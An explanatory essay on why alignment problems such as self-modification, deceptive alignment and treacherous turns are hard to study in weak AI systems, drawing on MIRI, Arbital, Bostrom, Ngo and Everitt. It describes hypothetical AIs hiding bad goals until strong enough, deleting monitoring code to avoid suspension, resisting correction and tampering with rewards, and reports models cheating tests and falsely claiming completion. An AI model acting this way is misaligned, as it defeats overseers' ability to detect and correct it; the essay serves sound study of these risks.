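# Why alignment problems such as self-modification are hard to study before AI is superintelligent

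## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed it as the question of how to build agents that behave as the user intends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system must keep doing what people want as it becomes more capable. This condition is demanding because researchers can experiment only on existing systems, while much of the worry concerns superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls keeping such a system aligned the "superalignment problem" and lists it as a long-term challenge.

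According to an old argument in the field, experiments on present systems are a poor guide to superintelligent AI. Some alignment problems appear, or become difficult, only when a system can outthink the people checking it, rewrite itself, or take options that weaker systems lack.

### Training, agents and self-modification

Developers shape much of a modern AI system's behaviour through training by reward. The system produces an output, an overseer (a person or another AI system) scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave the example of an AI system that writes a story for a human to grade. The training favours stories that the human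 will grade highly, and these are the good stories only if the human can tell which stories are good. A plagiarised story might get top marks, since copying a text takes less work than searching a library for the original.

Most of these systems today are language models, neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through further training, some of it by reward. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. An agent can edit files and run code this way, and in principle those files can include the software that the agent itself runs on.

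Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, weights, goals or successor, whether by choice or as a side effect of something else it does. In MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, explained why an agent's goals might survive such changes. Gandhi does not want murders to happen. If he were offered a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he understood what it did, he would refuse it because taking it would lead to murders. By the same reasoning, an agent that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself would choose rewrites that preserve its goals, whatever those goals are. This is called goal preservation. Yudkowsky could not test the reasoning because, as he put it, "We don't actually have these little self-modifying agents running around."

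### Where the argument came from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, ran into the same difficulty in a post on his AI control blog, a collection of speculations about how to design safe AI. Arbital's copy of *Scalable AI control* preserves it. Christiano described the problem as a gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. He then remarked that, whether or not such a gap could come to exist, "today it doesn't seem to", and asked whether empirical work on the problem was possible at all. (He thought it was, and proposed looking for methods that keep working as systems improve.)

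Christiano's example was a button that lets the user reward a learning system whenever it does as asked. This works with weak systems. But a system that is better than the user at planning parties will end up producing plans that look good to the user, and a system that is good enough at handling people may get its reward by deceiving or threatening them. He guessed that things would turn out fine even if nobody did anything special about the problem, and he studied the bad trajectories because that seemed the way to make them less likely.

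*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list posted on the forum LessWrong, gives dozens of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability or better across the board) to kill everyone. In point 13 of MIRI's text of the list, Yudkowsky writes that many alignment problems of superintelligence "will not naturally appear" while systems are still too weak to be dangerous. His example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If, knowing nothing else, we guess that this problem is the median one in order of appearance, then about half of all the problems will first appear only after that kind of deception has begun. The one-half comes from an assumption of ignorance rather than from data, so it would change a lot if deception came early or late in the order.

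### The premises

Put generally, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some alignment problems depend on abilities or options that weaker systems lack.
2. Experiments on weaker systems therefore miss these problems, or make them look easy.
3. Once a system has the abilities, a failure may be impossible to undo.
4. So trial and error is unreliable where it matters most.

A toy case from the 2016 MIRI talk shows how the first two premises work. A robot's goal gives it a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. If the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it, the action with the higher score is the one everyone wants. Suppose the robot then gets more options while the scoring stays the same. No amount of water makes it completely certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises the expected score slightly, and the best plan never involves stopping.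 Somebody might switch the robot off, so building a few more robots to keep filling the cauldron also raises the expected score. The goal was flawed from the beginning, but the two-option robot would have passed any test.

Premise 1 applies to only some problems, and others may shrink as systems improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible routes to superintelligence, leaves open whether superhuman AIs will be easier or harder to align. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical paper, illustrates how a problem might shrink with a standard example of learning the wrong goal, in which an agent collects keys and ignores the chests. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and it would be odd to assume that a superintelligence could not. I find this persuasive for errors that come from misunderstanding an instruction.

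It is weaker against the cauldron case, where the robot could fully understand what people wanted and still have a different goal.

Premise 2 also doesn't quite follow from premise 1. A problem that depends on an ability AI systems lack will not appear on its own, but researchers might give the system a stand-in for that ability, or weaken the overseer instead of strengthening the system. The strength of the argument depends largely on how good the stand-ins are.

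Yudkowsky illustrates premise 3 with space probes. Engineers on the ground can send a probe new software, unless the fault stops it receiving updates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives mathematical models in which catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about a system's alignment. It also raises the fear that a runaway would come without warning, and that a system maximising the wrong thing would try to get round any correction. The paper concedes that an optimist can reply that the models show only that catastrophic stand-ins for human values exist, not how likely developers are to end up with one. This supports the "may" in premise 3, but probably nothing stronger.

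*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a current form of the conclusion. Science as a whole tolerates bad judgement because later work exposes it. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and the theory of relativity in 1905 led physics to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers have no comparably safe way to discover their mistakes, because if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error.

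### The problems usually named

Five problems come up again and again in this literature.

| Problem | What goes wrong in a strong system | Why it looks absent or easy in a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | The system rewrites itself or builds its successor, and a wrong goal may persist or a right one may be lost | It cannot change itself much or foresee the effects, so nobody sees which goals it would keep |
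| Judging work beyond the overseer's ability | Reward goes to work that looks good instead of work that is good | The overseer can still check the work |
| Interference with the reward signal | Seizing the source of the reward pays better than doing the task | The source is out of reach, so doing the task is the only way to score |
| Incentives to resist correction | Preventing a shutdown or an edit makes the goal more likely to come about | It has no working model of its developers and could not stop them anyway |
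| Extreme solutions that satisfy the letter of a goal | The best-scoring option is one that nobody wanted | It has few options, and the best-scoring one is usually the intended one |

Even a very small incentive to resist correction can determine which plan a system chooses. In Taylor's MIRI talk, a robot that simply walks over and makes a sandwich has a 99.9% chance of success. A plan that also keeps humans from stepping in might reach 99.9999%. A system that ranks plans by their chance of success will prefer the second plan, but a weak robot doesn't have that plan among its options.

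In his 2016 talk, Yudkowsky distinguishes disasters that require an AI to have an absolute level of ability, such as understanding that programmers exist and may edit its goals, from disasters that require it to have an advantage over the humans involved. An experimenter can create such an advantage today by choosing a weak overseer, but cannot create an absolute level of ability that no system has yet reached. In his post on Arbital, Christiano acknowledges that some difficulties may depend on such a level.

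How well people can judge an AI's work depends mostly on how capable they are relative to it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, notes that people can quickly spot faults in simple systems by looking, but that this stops being enough as systems grow more powerful. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated the decline by modelling how often weaker, trusted systems would succeed in overseeing a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favourite, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These figures come from a model fitted to games, so they are weak evidence of the actual rate for a superintelligence, but they show that researchers can start studying this problem before one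 exists.

Resistance to correction looks harder to study in less capable systems. In MIRI's revised edition of Yudkowsky's list, he suggests that many lines of reasoning against accepting correction may first appear only at high levels of intelligence. He also says that a system seriously evaluates the option of overpowering its developers only when it expects to succeed.

### A strong version and a weak version

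The argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, nobody can observe these problems before AI is superintelligent, which would make present-day experiments on them close to worthless. In the weak version, researchers can observe the problems earlier, but only in partial or distorted form, so experiments are still worth doing and the hard part is interpreting the results.

Yudkowsky qualifies the strong version. The word "naturally" in point 13 leaves room for researchers to produce a problem early on purpose. For that to help, he says, they would have to forecast the right problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise naturally. He doubts that anyone will manage all three.

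Other authors plainly take the weak side. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that empirical work was not straightforward, since no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, but that experiments could still give experience with many, though not all, of the challenges. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, written for a general audience, Holden Karnofsky compared the research of the time to studying human medicine on lab mice, which is informative "up to a point, but only up to a point".

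One clear observation of a problem in a weaker system refutes the strong version for that problem. The weak version is harder to refute, because its defenders can read a mild failure as an early form of a severe one and the absence of failure as what they expected. The sceptical *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* counts the same mildness as evidence for the other side, because no known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree of error that a catastrophe would need. Evidence from present systems can settle the dispute only if defenders of the weak version say which feature of a problem those systems lack and what difference it would make.

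Some of the gap that Christiano could not see is now visible. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reports having finished in 29% of samples. These findings count against the strong version where it concerns overseers and their scores. They do not yet show the deception in point 13, where a system deliberately makes itself look more aligned than it is. Bowkis and colleagues add that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intent in the reasoning they write before acting, and a stronger system might not do this.

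The AI systems of 2026 are far stronger than those Christiano and Yudkowsky were writing about. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures and compared the agents with 28 human researchers. The premises therefore need to be rechecked for each problem separately.

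## How a flaw can stay hidden while a system is weak

The obvious response to the argument is to test an AI system thoroughly in a restricted setting before releasing it. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "safety test objection" to stories of AI catastrophe. Arbital's *Context disaster*, a page on an alignment wiki, answers it by comparing the weak system under test to a barrel of balls, A, and the same system with more ability or more freedom to a second barrel, B. Someone who draws many balls at random from barrel A can estimate what the next ball from A will be like, with a known chance of error, but has no such guarantee about barrel B. The two barrels may well be alike, but that is a separate judgement that no amount of drawing from A can settle.

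A context change is a difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. Arbital accepts that the argument needs specific reasons to expect such a difference, not just a general doubt that the future will resemble the past. A flawed system might pass its tests because it has too few options for the flaw to matter, because its overseer can still recognise bad work, or because misbehaving would not yet benefit it.

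### Too few options

One early published proposal for aligning AI was to teach it to aim for smiles by showing it pictures of smiling people. A weak AI has hardly any way to make people smile except by doing its work well, so testers see a helpful system and pleased users. If it later gained robotic hands, a knowledge of drugs, or the ability to build microscopic machines, it could, according to Arbital, stretch people's mouths into smiles, give them heroin, or cover whole galaxies with tiny smiley faces. All of these would score well on a count of smiles, and the last would score highest by far.

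The numbers below are only an illustration. U is the score an AI gives a policy (a plan of action), and V is what the policy is worth to humans.

| Policy | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C, available only later | 20 | −100 |

While A and B are the only options, the AI picks A, which is also better for humans. Testers can run the system a thousand times and get A every time. Even if they could read the AI's scores, they would feel reassured, since its 8 for A and 5 for B are very close to the human values of 8 and 6. When C becomes possible, the AI picks it with the same goal as before, because C scores 20, and humans lose 100.

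Improvement can even look like evidence of safety. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines years in which driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians as their software gets smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true of those systems. In the example above, a smarter system would carry out A better, which raises both U and V. The trend reverses only once the system is smart enough to carry out C.

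Image classifiers give some evidence that a wide search turns up cases like C. Taylor's MIRI talk describes a classifier that correctly labelled a picture as a panda, with 57% confidence. After Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made a tiny change to the picture, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A tester who used only ordinary photographs would probably never have found the fault. However, the researchers searched for the altered picture themselves, so this is evidence that learned concepts have faults in places nobody has checked, but much weaker evidence that an AI would seek out and find those faults on its own.

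### A capable overseer

A faulty training signal does little harm while the overseer can recognise bad work, because a weak system lacks the skill to produce bad work that looks good. As the work gets longer or more technical (for example, a large program that may contain security holes), the overseer misses more faults, and training starts to reinforce work that only looks right.

Testers may see nothing wrong at any stage. They are often the overseers themselves or people with the same blind spots, so a trick that gets a high reward in training also gets a good test result.

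A flaw can stay hidden even when a system is no smarter than its overseer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early case in which Amodei and colleagues used human feedback to teach a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching, so they rewarded it. A second camera would probably have shown that the claw wasn't holding the ball.

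Some kinds of bad work are also easier to produce than to detect. Taylor's MIRI talk gives the example of a secret message hidden in a story. As the problem gets larger, the time needed to hide the message may grow fairly slowly, while the time to find it may grow exponentially. A system well below human level could therefore have the advantage over whoever checks its work.

Here the flaw starts in the training signal. Unlike the AI in the smile example, which had a bad goal from the beginning, the system may have no unwanted tendency until the overseer's mistakes give it one. Overseers can punish the misconduct they catch, but as Ngo and colleagues point out, this also teaches the system which misconduct goes unnoticed. It is then hard to tell whether the system behaves better or just hides its misconduct better. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which more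 training on human feedback made language models better at convincing people that false answers were correct. The protection that a capable overseer provides has therefore already started to fail in some cases.

### Concealment that does not pay

A system may want to misbehave, have the means to try, and still behave well because it would probably fail. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that misconduct is worth 10 to a system if it succeeds and costs 90 if the overseers catch it. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain is

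10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90,

which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9. A system with a 20% chance of success would lose 70 on average by trying, so it behaves well in every test. At 80% the expected loss has shrunk to 10, and it still behaves well in every test. At 95% the expected gain is 5, and the system misbehaves. Its chances improved steadily all along, but its behaviour gave no sign of this until the end.

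Harsher penalties make misconduct rarer, but the misconduct that still occurs is more likely to succeed. With a penalty of 990, the system would wait for a 99% chance of success.

The system in this example is just turning down a bad bet, not deceiving anyone. *Treacherous Turn*, a short account of the idea, makes a similar point about agents too weak to take what they want by force. Such an agent may prefer to cooperate and trade, which can look like concern for others, but it stops once it can get more by force.

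An AI can also behave well to stop its programmers from correcting its goal. In a longer version of the smile story on Arbital, the AI first finds out that it can produce smiles by tickling people, and the programmers change its goal to rule this out. Later it realises that heroin would make people extremely "happy" as its goal defines the word. Because of the earlier change, it expects that if it tried heroin now, the programmers would edit its goal again, and its future self would no longer want to give people heroin. So it doesn't give anyone heroin, and it behaves as reassuringly as it can.

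Ngo and colleagues explain how training could fail to correct such a system. Suppose two systems both prefer some action other than the one that training rewards. One thinks only about the present, so it takes the action it prefers, and training changes it until it stops. The other thinks ahead and takes the rewarded action throughout, so training leaves its preference unchanged, and it acts on that preference after training ends. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

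An AI might conceal a flaw without trying to preserve itself. Bostrom suggests that it could accept being shut down if it expected its programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It might even malfunction in an interesting way so that the engineers who examined it would have false confidence in their next design.

The numerical example assumes, however, that the system knows its own chances. A system that has a 20% chance of success but believes it has 95% will try, and the overseers will usually catch it. If systems acquire unwanted goals before they can judge well what they can get away with, we should see many clumsy attempts first. The argument for concealment holds only if good judgement comes early, or at least if developers mistake the clumsy attempts for ordinary bugs.

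### The conditions in symbols

Arbital gives a semi-formal account that covers both the smile-maximiser and the concealing system. U is now the AI's utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. V does the same for human values, with 0 as the value of never running the AI. At an early time t, the AI can understand and carry out a narrow set of policies, Π₁, and by a later time u this set has widened to Π₂.

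At each time, the AI follows the policy with the highest expected U among those it has found. Its early choice is π₁ and its later one is π₂. The AI and its programmers may disagree about what a policy will lead to, so P denotes the AI's probabilities and Q the programmers', with a subscript for the time. In this notation, the two kinds of failure differ in a single entry.

| Expected value to humans | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
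|---|---|---|
| Of π₁, as the programmers see it at t (Qₜ) | V > 0 | V > 0 |
| Of π₁, as the AI sees it at t (Pₜ) | V > 0 | V < 0 |
| Of π₂, as the AI sees it at u (Pᵤ) | V < 0 | V < 0 |

In the case of "more options, more problems", the AI and the programmers both mistakenly expect a good result at time t, so asking the AI about its plans would give no warning. The earlier example with policies A, B and C fits this column, with 8 in the first two rows and −100 in the last.

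In a treacherous turn, the AI already expects a bad outcome that the programmers don't. Suppose its early policy is "do A for now, and C as soon as it becomes possible". The programmers see A and expect 8, while the AI expects −100. To capture this, a longer version of the formula splits V by time. The AI expects the outcome to be good for humans up to time u but bad over the whole future. Testers see only what happens before u, so their observations fit both columns equally well.

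The term "treacherous turn" comes from Bostrom, who also applies it to cases without concealment. One of his examples is an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. It works hard and gives helpful answers until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal better. If the AI acts on this discovery at once, it never hides a plan. Bostrom still calls this a treacherous turn, while Arbital puts it under "more options, more problems". The narrower use is more helpful for thinking about tests, because testers have a reason to look for a hidden plan only if the system conceals something.

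The two columns don't cover everything that could go wrong. Arbital has a leftover category called "revving into the red", where some part of a system goes wrong because it is working harder. For example, an AI might give simpler explanations of the world a higher probability, which works well while it considers only ordinary explanations. With more computing power, it starts considering exotic ones in which its actions have enormous effects. If the size of the effects grows faster than the probabilities shrink, tiny chances of vast effects determine its decisions. The AI has no plan to deceive anyone, and it can have the same options as before.

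### Why patching may not remove the flaw

Correcting each fault as it appears may fail, and one reason is what Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's curse, which combines two older ideas.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines even if the lines weren't useful. The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect that occurs even without such an incentive. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates it with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of their value have a standard deviation of about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and our estimates have a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased. But if we choose the action with the highest estimate, there is about a 90% chance of choosing a bad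 one, because only one of the five bad actions has to be greatly overestimated.

Together, the two produce Goodhart's curse, in which an AI that searches hard for policies with high U also tends to find ones where U is higher than V. This can happen even if the AI isn't looking for loopholes, because errors in its favour are an easy way to get high scores. The problem gets worse as the search widens, since a larger set of policies contains more and bigger errors. The programmers can fix only the errors that have come up so far, and a stronger system will search policies that nobody has checked.

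It is less clear how often this ends in disaster. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. Suppose the true value of a policy and the error in its score are independent, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A policy that scores 10 points above average will then be about 5 points better than average. The score overstates how good the policy is, but choosing the highest score is still the best strategy and gives a good result. The smile example is different because the very highest scores belong to outcomes with almost no human value. Experiments are needed to show which example real training signals resemble, and researchers have started to measure how far optimisation can go before results get worse.

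A second reason is the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. In the example of policies A, B and C, the programmers might subtract 100 from the score of anything the AI recognises as C. C's score then falls from 20 to −80, and the AI returns to A. As far as any test can show, the patch has worked. Then a policy similar to C becomes available, with a U of 19 and a V of −95. The penalty does not cover it, so the AI picks it.

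Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The programmers penalise giving people heroin, so it plans to give them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch, it goes back to helping landladies take out the rubbish, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and discovers that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

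The pattern occurs only when the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, in a setting too complicated for anyone to list every action similar to a banned one. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), we can ban the central square and check that no other square plays the same role, but nobody can run that check on every chemical that makes people happy. Even in a complicated setting, patches are unnecessary if programmers can state the goal exactly, as they can for winning at chess.

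In the comments under the page, someone called Paul, almost certainly Christiano, replies that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise one thing minus a list of exceptions. He agrees that the difficulty is real but sees it as a reason to avoid the whole design. This is a fair point about hand-written penalties, but the problem can return in systems that learn their goals. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for profitable plans will probably find some that fit its concept but not ours.

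Arbital also describes how a flaw could stay hidden in an AI that treats its goal as a guess and keeps learning what people really want. The programmers define human values by some formal target that refers to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so when people shout "stop!" it takes this as information about the target and stops. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain about the target, which turns out to favor giving people heroin. It no longer learns anything new from the shouting, so it carries on. The definition was wrong from the start, but testers would not have seen the flaw earlier, because the AI stopped whenever people objected while it was still uncertain about the target.

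The page suggests two possible remedies. One is to build systems that search less hard and stop at a good enough plan. The other is to keep them close to plans people have already approved, instead of banning the bad ones. Both would narrow the search that makes the curse dangerous, but an error in defining "good enough" or "close" could become a loophole.

### What the routes assume, and whether present models fit

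The formal account assumes that the AI behaves coherently enough for us to treat it as having one consistent utility function. It makes the same assumption about human values, which Arbital admits may be a pretence. These are strong assumptions, and the three ways of hiding a flaw depend on them to different degrees.

The capable-overseer route requires only that training reinforces whatever the overseer rewards. The system with the claw needed no long-term plan to learn its trick. The too-few-options route requires more, because the system must rank new possibilities by the same standard as old ones and choose among them fairly consistently. If a model's apparent goals shifted with the wording of a request, it might choose option C only sometimes, or never.

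Deliberate concealment is the most demanding. The system must keep the same goal for a long time, care about what happens after its current task, understand that its developers may change it, and plan around this. (Simple avoidance of detection can arise with much less. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards.)

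The main objection is that present models may not be like this. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, and Ngo and colleagues themselves call it an open question how far networks of this general kind plan towards internal goals. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if it learns them through interaction as its intelligence grows towards the human level, in which case a well-taught system would have nothing to conceal.

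Ngo and colleagues point out that a model can understand what people want without sharing their values. The training algorithm, rather than the model, determines the model's goals by selecting whatever scores well. A model that knows what people want can score well either by wanting the same thing or by pretending to. This does not show that pretending is the more likely result.

Two results cited in the 2025 update by Ngo and colleagues make the assumptions of a coherent, far-sighted system somewhat more plausible. Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences fit the axioms of utility theory better as the models become more capable. Greenblatt and colleagues observed Anthropic's Claude models planning beyond the current task to stop training from changing their goals. But a few episodes of planning don't show that a goal would stay fixed through years of training and use.

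Incoherence may help testers for now. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model with an unwanted tendency might occasionally act on it even when doing so isn't worthwhile. If it did so once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 tests would find about ten cases. Tests of the system in the numerical example, which never makes a bad bet, would find none. If models do become more consistent as they improve, testers will lose some of these accidental warnings.

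## What theory predicts for agents that can rewrite themselves

An AI that hides a bad goal until it is strong enough to act on it must keep that goal until then. If the AI can rewrite itself, it could change the goal on purpose or damage it by accident. Theorists began working out what a self-modifying agent would do long before anyone could test their predictions. Their answers depend heavily on how the agent judges its own future.

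### Reasons to change and reasons to stay the same

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, even if their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is a drive towards self-improvement. Faster code and better plans would help an AI make more paper clips or cure malaria, so an AI with either goal has a reason to improve itself.

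Another is goal preservation, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Omohundro concluded that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification. The paper-clip AI would be an exception if somebody credibly offered it more paper clips than it could ever make, on condition that it stopped caring about them afterwards, because accepting would serve its present goal.

A standard example shows how goal preservation could undo a safety measure. Programmers install code that checks for a certain kind of bad thought. When the code detects one, it suspends the AI to disk and alerts the programmers, who can then edit the AI's goal. This works in every test. Later, a more advanced version of the AI examines its own program and works out what the code is for. Suppose the AI expects to score 100 by its present goal if nobody interferes and 20 if the programmers edit that goal, and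 it thinks there is a 5% chance that the code will ever suspend it. Its expected score is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 if it keeps the code and 100 if it deletes the code, so it deletes the code.

The AI made decisions the same way throughout. Unlike an AI planning a treacherous turn, it wasn't hiding anything during the tests, because it had never considered the block. The tests showed that the block could suspend an AI that didn't understand it, but they couldn't have shown more than that. The calculation would come out differently for an AI that expected the programmers' edits to help, for example because it was unsure what its goal should be.

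### Three ways to value a rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they considered.

In one model of self-modification, an agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. Each action has two parts. One affects the world, such as a move in chess. The other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current one again. The utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later scores count less. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

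The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₜ₊₁ is the one its action installs. Its present policy is π, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy its action installs. E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything after this step, calculated by the same rule. The agents value an action as follows.

- **Hedonistic:** E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]
- **Ignorant:** E[uₜ + γV(π)]
- **Realistic:** E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that rewriting itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its rewritten version will act.

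Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent averages 0.6 per step by the original function when it plays properly. After replacing the function, it has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it then plays at random and averages 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent still makes a proper move in the step when it triggers the bug.

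| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Keeps it |

The general results match the table. For a hedonistic agent, installing the function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy in every situation, because no other policy can score more than 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards, the agent may care only about staying switched on to keep receiving its score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen.

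An ignorant agent always assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in how they modify the agent. It may therefore keep its utility function for years and then replace it for no reason, or damage its own circuits. In the example, it would expect 6 and get 1.5.

A realistic agent with an optimal first policy will only install policies that choose equally good actions by the original utility function. The proof shows this one step at a time. If a new policy would choose worse actions after some possible observation, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent wouldn't install it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion, but for an agent that modifies itself only when this brings a strict gain. Such an agent stays the same whenever there is a tie, so the rule would protect an ignorant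 agent too. The later theorem covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since these agents maximise what defines good performance. The more useful finding is that preserving a goal requires two separate features. The agent must predict how its changed self would act, and it must judge the results by its present goal. An AI could lack either feature and still be very intelligent in other ways.

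The theorem also does not rule out several dangers. A realistic agent keeps its utility function even if the designers got it wrong, so it resists their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about human values, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers the expected score. And the chess agent could keep its utility function but tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins, which is not self-modification under the model's definition.

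### Whether learning counts as self-modification

Training changes a neural network's weights, so it can seem odd to treat self-modification as a special ability of future systems. A commenter on a 2013 LessWrong post about *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* argued that any agent that takes in information is constantly modifying itself.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this by defining a policy as a rule that takes the agent's whole history and gives its next action. Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps updating its estimates of how good each action is, follows one such rule throughout, because the updates are part of the rule. By contrast, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself, because it follows a different rule from then on.

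Another commenter under the LessWrong post made the same distinction with Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A running machine changes the symbols on its tape but not its table of instructions. Someone replied that this doesn't settle much. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's instructions from its tape, so a machine with a fixed table can imitate one that rewrites its own. This distinction is even harder to draw for a physical agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, concede that self-modification may not be definable when the agent has no clear boundary with its environment.

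The objection refutes the idea that self-modification is a sharp category that present systems lack, but it weakens the predictions less. The three agents above differ in whether they consider how an action will change their later choices, and we can ask this about any system that learns. A language model in ordinary training usually has no control over how its weights change, so none of the three value functions describes it very well. They start to apply when the model's actions affect its own training and it chooses those actions partly for that reason.

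### How small mistakes can add up

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always find the best action. Tětek and colleagues kept the model but made the agents imperfect in four ways. An agent might choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily. A number ε limits each of the first three errors.

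Only the first kind of imperfection gets worse over time. If an agent's choice at step 1 can cost it at most ε in expected total value, then after t − 1 steps of possible self-modification the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with t because of discounting, and the second is the most the agent can lose. A loss of size δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a small loss now will also tolerate a much larger one if it is far enough in the future.

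For example, if γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent's choice loses at most 1% of the possible total of 10.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 6.1 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit in a world with two actions, a useful one that scores 1 and a useless one that scores 0. At every step the agent installs the next in a series of policies. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the useful action and all later ones take the useless action. Seen from step 1, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowed 0.1. Someone who tested the agent for only the first 44 steps would see perfect behaviour and miss that every later action is useless.

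An agent that can't rewrite itself still has its original skill at step 45, so it loses at most 0.1 from then on. The agent in the example left its later choices to policies that didn't have to meet that standard.

The decline comes later for a more patient agent. With γ = 0.99 and an error that is again 1% of the possible total, the bound reaches a complete loss at step 460 instead of step 45.

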